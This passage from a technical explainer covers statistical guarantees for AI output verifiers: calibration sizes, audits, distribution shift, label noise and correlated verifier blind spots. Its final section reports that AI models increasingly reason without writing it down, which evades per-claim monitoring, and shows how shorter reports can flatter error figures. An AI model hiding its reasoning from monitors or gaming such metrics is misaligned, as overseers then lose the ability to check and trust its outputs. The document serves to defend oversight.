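Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and error target, with targets from 5% to 20%. The most successful of three statistical methods certified a threshold in only 80 of them. All 80 met their targets on the test data. Most of the failures to certify were to be expected given the floor, since the average error was between 33% and 80% on seven of the eight datasets.

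When a target is unreachable, the set of accepted outputs is therefore empty or nearly empty. A supplier can hide this by reporting the error rate without the share accepted, so the utility should always ask for both. The utility can estimate μ by labelling a random sample of its own reports. By Kotte's formula, 1,000 labels are enough to estimate the floor for a 10% target to within about four percentage points.

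### How many labelled cases?

The minimum size of the calibration set depends on whether the guarantee holds on average over calibration sets or, with a stated confidence, for the particular set the utility has. An average guarantee needs at least 1/a − 1 cases, as with the filters described earlier, so a 5% target needs at least 19.

A guarantee with 90% confidence takes more examples. Only flawed outputs count if the guarantee limits missed errors, and only sound ones if it limits false alarms. Suppose the utility has n known flawed outputs and sets the threshold just strict enough to stop them all. The threshold lets through more than 5% of flawed outputs only if none of the n examples came from the 5% of flawed outputs that look safest to the verifier. The probability of that is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 10% at n = 45.

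| Target | On average | With 90% confidence | With 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 230 | 299 |

With only the minimum number of flawed outputs in the calibration set, the threshold must catch all of them, so one with an unusually good score can force a threshold that withholds nearly everything. With 77 flawed outputs instead of 45, the threshold can let one through and still meet a 5% target.

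If 2% of reports are flawed, the utility has to label about 2,250 reports to find 45 flawed ones, and about 11,500 to find 230.

Once the system is running, an auditor can test the error rate directly by checking a random sample of accepted reports. If the true rate is r, the chance that all n reports in the sample are sound is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives r ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if the auditor finds no errors in n reports, the rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. Supporting a claimed rate of 5% therefore takes about 60 reports with no errors, and supporting 1% takes about 300. If the auditor finds one error, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

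An audit can also show that a stated rate is wrong. If the true rate were 5%, an audit of 100 accepted reports would find ten or more flawed ones only about 3% of the time, so the utility should take such a result back to the supplier. The sample has to be drawn at random from whatever the guarantee counts, so it can't consist only of reports that engineers complained about.

### When the new cases differ from the old ones

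A threshold calibrated on one kind of case can't be relied on to keep the same error rate on another. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them unchanged to another, in 16 combinations of model and dataset pair. Some transfers were from names in news articles to names in social media posts or Wikipedia, and others were from trivia questions to questions people had typed into Google. The target was an average error of at most 10% among accepted outputs. The thresholds missed it in 14 of the 16 transfers, and in 12 of those the average error was above 30%. The other two met the target by accepting almost no outputs.

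Average error rates on the new tasks were 40% to 84% before any checking, so the floor for a 10% target was between 33% and 82%. Meeting the target was possible in principle, but only by withholding far more than the old thresholds did.

Kotte also tested thresholds that adapt after each result, and they failed in 14 of the 16 transfers too. This comparison seems weak because the paper's update rule, as stated, lowers the score an output needs for acceptance when the error rate is above the target, so the system accepts more outputs after mistakes. An adaptive threshold that moved the other way might have done better.

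A monitor with *full feedback* had no violations in the 16 transfers. Full feedback means that the monitor receives a label of right or wrong for every output, including those it withheld. For each possible threshold, it keeps an upper bound on the average error of all outputs so far that would have passed at that threshold. The bound is valid at every moment, like the running e-values described earlier. The monitor withholds an output unless it passes at a threshold whose bound is within the target.

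The monitor accepted 65% to 97% of outputs on streams where the target was achievable, but those streams had easier tasks or looser targets than the 16 transfers.

Someone has to label every output, including those the monitor withholds. Kotte proves that labels for accepted outputs alone can't support such a guarantee if the cases can change arbitrarily. The system must decide whether to accept an output before learning whether it is right, so in the worst case the first one it accepts is wrong, and the only safe policy would be to accept nothing.

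Even with full feedback, the bound covers only an average over the whole history, so a sudden change after 1,000 sound outputs could let dozens of wrong ones through before the monitor reacted. Full feedback suits work where the correct answer is soon known anyway, such as forecasts of tomorrow's tank level.

Smaller changes can also raise the error rate. Cheung and colleagues calibrated CROP, their method for keeping the opening steps of a trace, at a 5% target on arithmetic problems and then applied it to grade-school word problems. The kept steps contained an error in 14.8% of traces. When they calibrated on the word problems and applied it to arithmetic, the rate was 5.1%, close to the target, though the theory doesn't guarantee that result. The difference is probably because the arithmetic traces contained fewer errors to begin with, so a lenient threshold was enough for them.

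The overall error rate can change even when the rate for each kind of case stays the same. In the earlier example, reports on routine faults had an error rate of 1% and those on unusual faults 21%, for an overall rate of 5%. If a hot summer raises the share of unusual faults from a fifth to a half, the overall rate rises to 11%, although the verifier has not changed.

Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, address this problem by training a classifier to estimate which group each new case belongs to, then giving more weight to calibration cases from groups that have become more common. The guarantee still holds if the classifier's estimates are right on average for the new mix. In their tests on detecting false answers from language models, their method caught close to the target share of errors as the mix changed, while the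 share caught by the standard method varied widely. However, weighting can't help with a kind of fault that is missing from the calibration set.

The utility can watch for shift without labels by comparing the verifier's new scores with the calibration scores. If 10% of calibration reports scored above 0.6 and 30% of this month's reports did, this month's reports are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. Matching scores are weaker evidence that nothing has shifted, because errors can become more common without changing the verifier's scores. A small random audit every month checks for that.

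### Groups inside the average

Even with no shift, some kinds of report can have a much higher error rate than average. Cheung and colleagues broke down their results at the 5% target by trace length and, for arithmetic, by problem difficulty.

| Group | Kept steps contain an error |
|---|---|
| Traces of 2 to 5 steps | 2.8% |
| Traces of 6 to 9 steps | 4.8% |
| Traces of 10 or more steps | 9.7% |
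| Arithmetic, two easier levels | 2.2% to 2.3% |
| Arithmetic, second-hardest level | 5.6% |
| Arithmetic, hardest level | 7.3% |

In arithmetic, the verifier seems to have done about as well on hard problems as on easy ones. The share of traces with an error rose from about 4% at the easier levels to 13.6% at the hardest, but CROP kept the error in roughly half of the flawed traces at every level. The levels differ mainly in how many errors there were to catch. A limit on the share of flawed traces that get through would have treated the levels almost equally and would also have shown how many errors were getting through.

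Someone who acts on accepted reports still needs to know the error rate for the kind of report she is reading. *Group-specific calibration* provides this by using each group's cases to set a separate threshold for that group, as in the earlier test with eight answer categories. The usual proof then holds within every group, because it only requires the new report to be exchangeable with the cases used to set its threshold.

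The utility has to choose the groups in advance, using features it can see before anyone checks the report, such as its length and the type of fault. It can't group reports by the position of the first error, because that is known only after the check.

Each group also needs its own calibration set. Limiting missed errors to 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 flawed reports per group, or 225 for five groups. Rare groups require collecting the most reports. If unusual pump faults make up 2% of all reports and a tenth of those reports are flawed, the utility has to collect about 22,500 reports to get 450 on unusual faults, of which 45 are flawed. Noh and colleagues point out that the guarantee also holds for small groups, but with stricter thresholds that keep fewer claims.

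Making the groups ever smaller doesn't lead to a guarantee for each individual question, which is impossible without further assumptions, as Ye, Pan and Li (2026) explain in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*. They instead use a threshold that varies smoothly with measured features of the question, such as its estimated difficulty. The guarantee then holds on average over weightings of those features rather than for separate groups. In their simulation, a single threshold missed its target on hard questions and was needlessly cautious on easy ones, while the varying threshold stayed close to the target in all ten difficulty bands.

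Their method returns a set of answers meant to include at least one correct one, so it uses a looser threshold for hard questions and returns a larger set. A filter that removes false claims has to be stricter on hard questions instead.

An ordinary audit can miss a higher error rate in long reports. If 100 audited reports contain no errors but only 20 of them are long, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the error rate of 3% for all reports but 15% for long ones (14% by the exact formula).

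### What the labels leave out

All these checks compare the verifier with labels, which can be wrong. Suppose 200 of 1,000 calibration reports are flawed and annotators notice 140 of them. With the error rate limited to 5% of all reports, the threshold can let through 50 of those 140, or about 36%. If the 60 unnoticed flaws pass at the same rate, another 21 get through and the true error rate is 7.1%. If the verifier overlooks the same flaws as the annotators and passes all 60, the true rate is 11%. In either case, an audit that used the same annotators would still measure about 5%.

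Labels made by a program can measure something other than whether a step is correct. A common way to label reasoning steps cheaply is to stop a solution after a given step, have a model finish it several times, and count how many attempts reach the correct answer. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, stress that this count gives only a noisy estimate of the chance of success from that step. With 16 attempts and a true chance of 50%, the observed share of successes has a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points. If a lab called a step sound whenever at least one of 16 attempts succeeded, a step with a 10% chance of success would be labeled sound 81% of the time.

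More attempts would reduce the noise, but the count would still measure whether the solution can be completed, not whether the step is true. If the pump report gives the wrong time for when the valve closed but ends with the right recommendation, this method can label that time as correct.

Li and colleagues train a verifier that predicts both the chance of success and how reliable that prediction is. Using it to pick the best of 16 solutions raised average accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points over a standard process reward model, depending on the underlying model. The verifier is therefore better at identifying which solution will succeed, but a guarantee about success still doesn't guarantee that the steps are true.

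To test its labels, the utility can have a second group of annotators recheck a random sample without seeing the first group's labels or the verifier's scores. Physical measurements, such as a technician dipping the tank, are better where they exist because they don't depend on the annotators' habits.

### Verifiers with the same blind spots

A guarantee can also hold exactly as stated and still be useless, because the verifier can't detect the errors that matter. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) tested three scores that compare an answer with the documents it should be based on. One measures how close their meanings are, another estimates whether the documents entail each sentence of the answer, and the third counts words in the answer with no near match in the documents. Sinha set thresholds to catch 95% of false answers.

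| | Errors caught | Sound answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All three scores combined, artificial errors | 95.8% | 0% |
| Closeness of meaning, real ChatGPT errors | 94.5% | 100% |
| Entailment, real ChatGPT errors | 94.2% | 100% |
| Unmatched words, real ChatGPT errors | 95.1% | 98% |
| All three scores combined, real ChatGPT errors | 94.5% | 100% |

The artificial errors were easy to spot because they were answers swapped in from other questions. ChatGPT's real errors were close to the documents in wording and subject. All three scores depend on that kind of similarity, so combining them added nothing. GPT-4o-mini, a language model that Sinha asked to judge the answers, still caught 67% of the real errors, though no more than that, and flagged only 7% of sound answers. To catch the same share of errors, the similarity scores would have had to flag about 78% of sound answers.

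Here the failure is easy to notice because the verifier flags everything. It would be much harder to notice if the utility had calibrated on artificial errors. The combined score's threshold for artificial errors was 0.47, and ChatGPT's real errors scored 0.33 on average, so most of them would probably have passed. A supplier that tests its verifier only on artificial errors may have made the same mistake without knowing it.

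A verifier from the same family as the reasoner may share its weaknesses. Cheung and colleagues found a related effect when they asked Llama-3.1-8B to solve arithmetic problems that another Llama model had got wrong. It repeated the same wrong answer 12.8% of the time when given only the question and 74.3% of the time when given the full trace. In one word problem, it rebuilt a false equation, 3(47) + 12 = 147, that CROP had removed from the trace, although it solved the problem correctly from the question alone. These models were repairing answers rather than judging them, but the result is a reason to have a verifier work out its own answer before it reads the reasoning.

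A second verifier's pass adds less evidence when it shares blind spots with the first. In the earlier example, a pass had an e-value of 8, so two independent passes have a combined e-value of 64. But if the second verifier accepts half of the false claims that got past the first, and still 80% of the sound ones, its pass has an e-value of only 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and the combined e-value is 12.8.

The utility can measure this overlap by running the second verifier on false claims that the first missed. The labels are again the main expense. If the first verifier misses 10% of false claims, the utility needs about 450 known false claims to find 45 that the verifier missed.

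### Reasoning that is never written down

Every per-claim guarantee covers only the claims that the AI system writes. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. A Chinese news article on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed problems of about six minutes at most.

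A premise the model never writes down has no node in the dependency graph, has no p-value, and belongs to no supporting set. The pump report's recommendation to restart at 06:00 might rest partly on an unwritten assumption that nobody would be working on the pump. Even if all eight written claims were true and passed every test, the restart could injure someone.

Unwritten reasoning can make the error figures look better. If each written claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a ten-claim argument has an 18% chance of containing an error. If a model leaves most of its reasoning unwritten and states only two claims, that chance falls to 4%, although its conclusion may be no more reliable. The utility should therefore be suspicious if reports get shorter and the per-output error rate falls, but the share of recommendations that turn out wrong does not. The utility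 also needs a new calibration set when a model writes less, since its reports no longer resemble the old ones.

A stricter labelling rule recovers part of the lost protection. If annotators and verifiers count a missing justification as an error, a conclusion that doesn't follow from the written premises fails, however the model reached it. The utility then has a guarantee about the written argument, which is often what an operator needs, because it doesn't matter how the model found a conclusion that follows from true premises.

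This works well for a proof but less well for a recommendation, which can follow sensibly from everything in the report and still be wrong because the report left something out. It also doesn't show why the model recommended the restart. Cheung and colleagues state that CROP does not certify that the written steps led to the answer, and the same is true of every other method described here. For actions that could injure someone, the utility should also calibrate and audit on outcomes by recording whether each restart was safe, because that label doesn't depend on what the model wrote.
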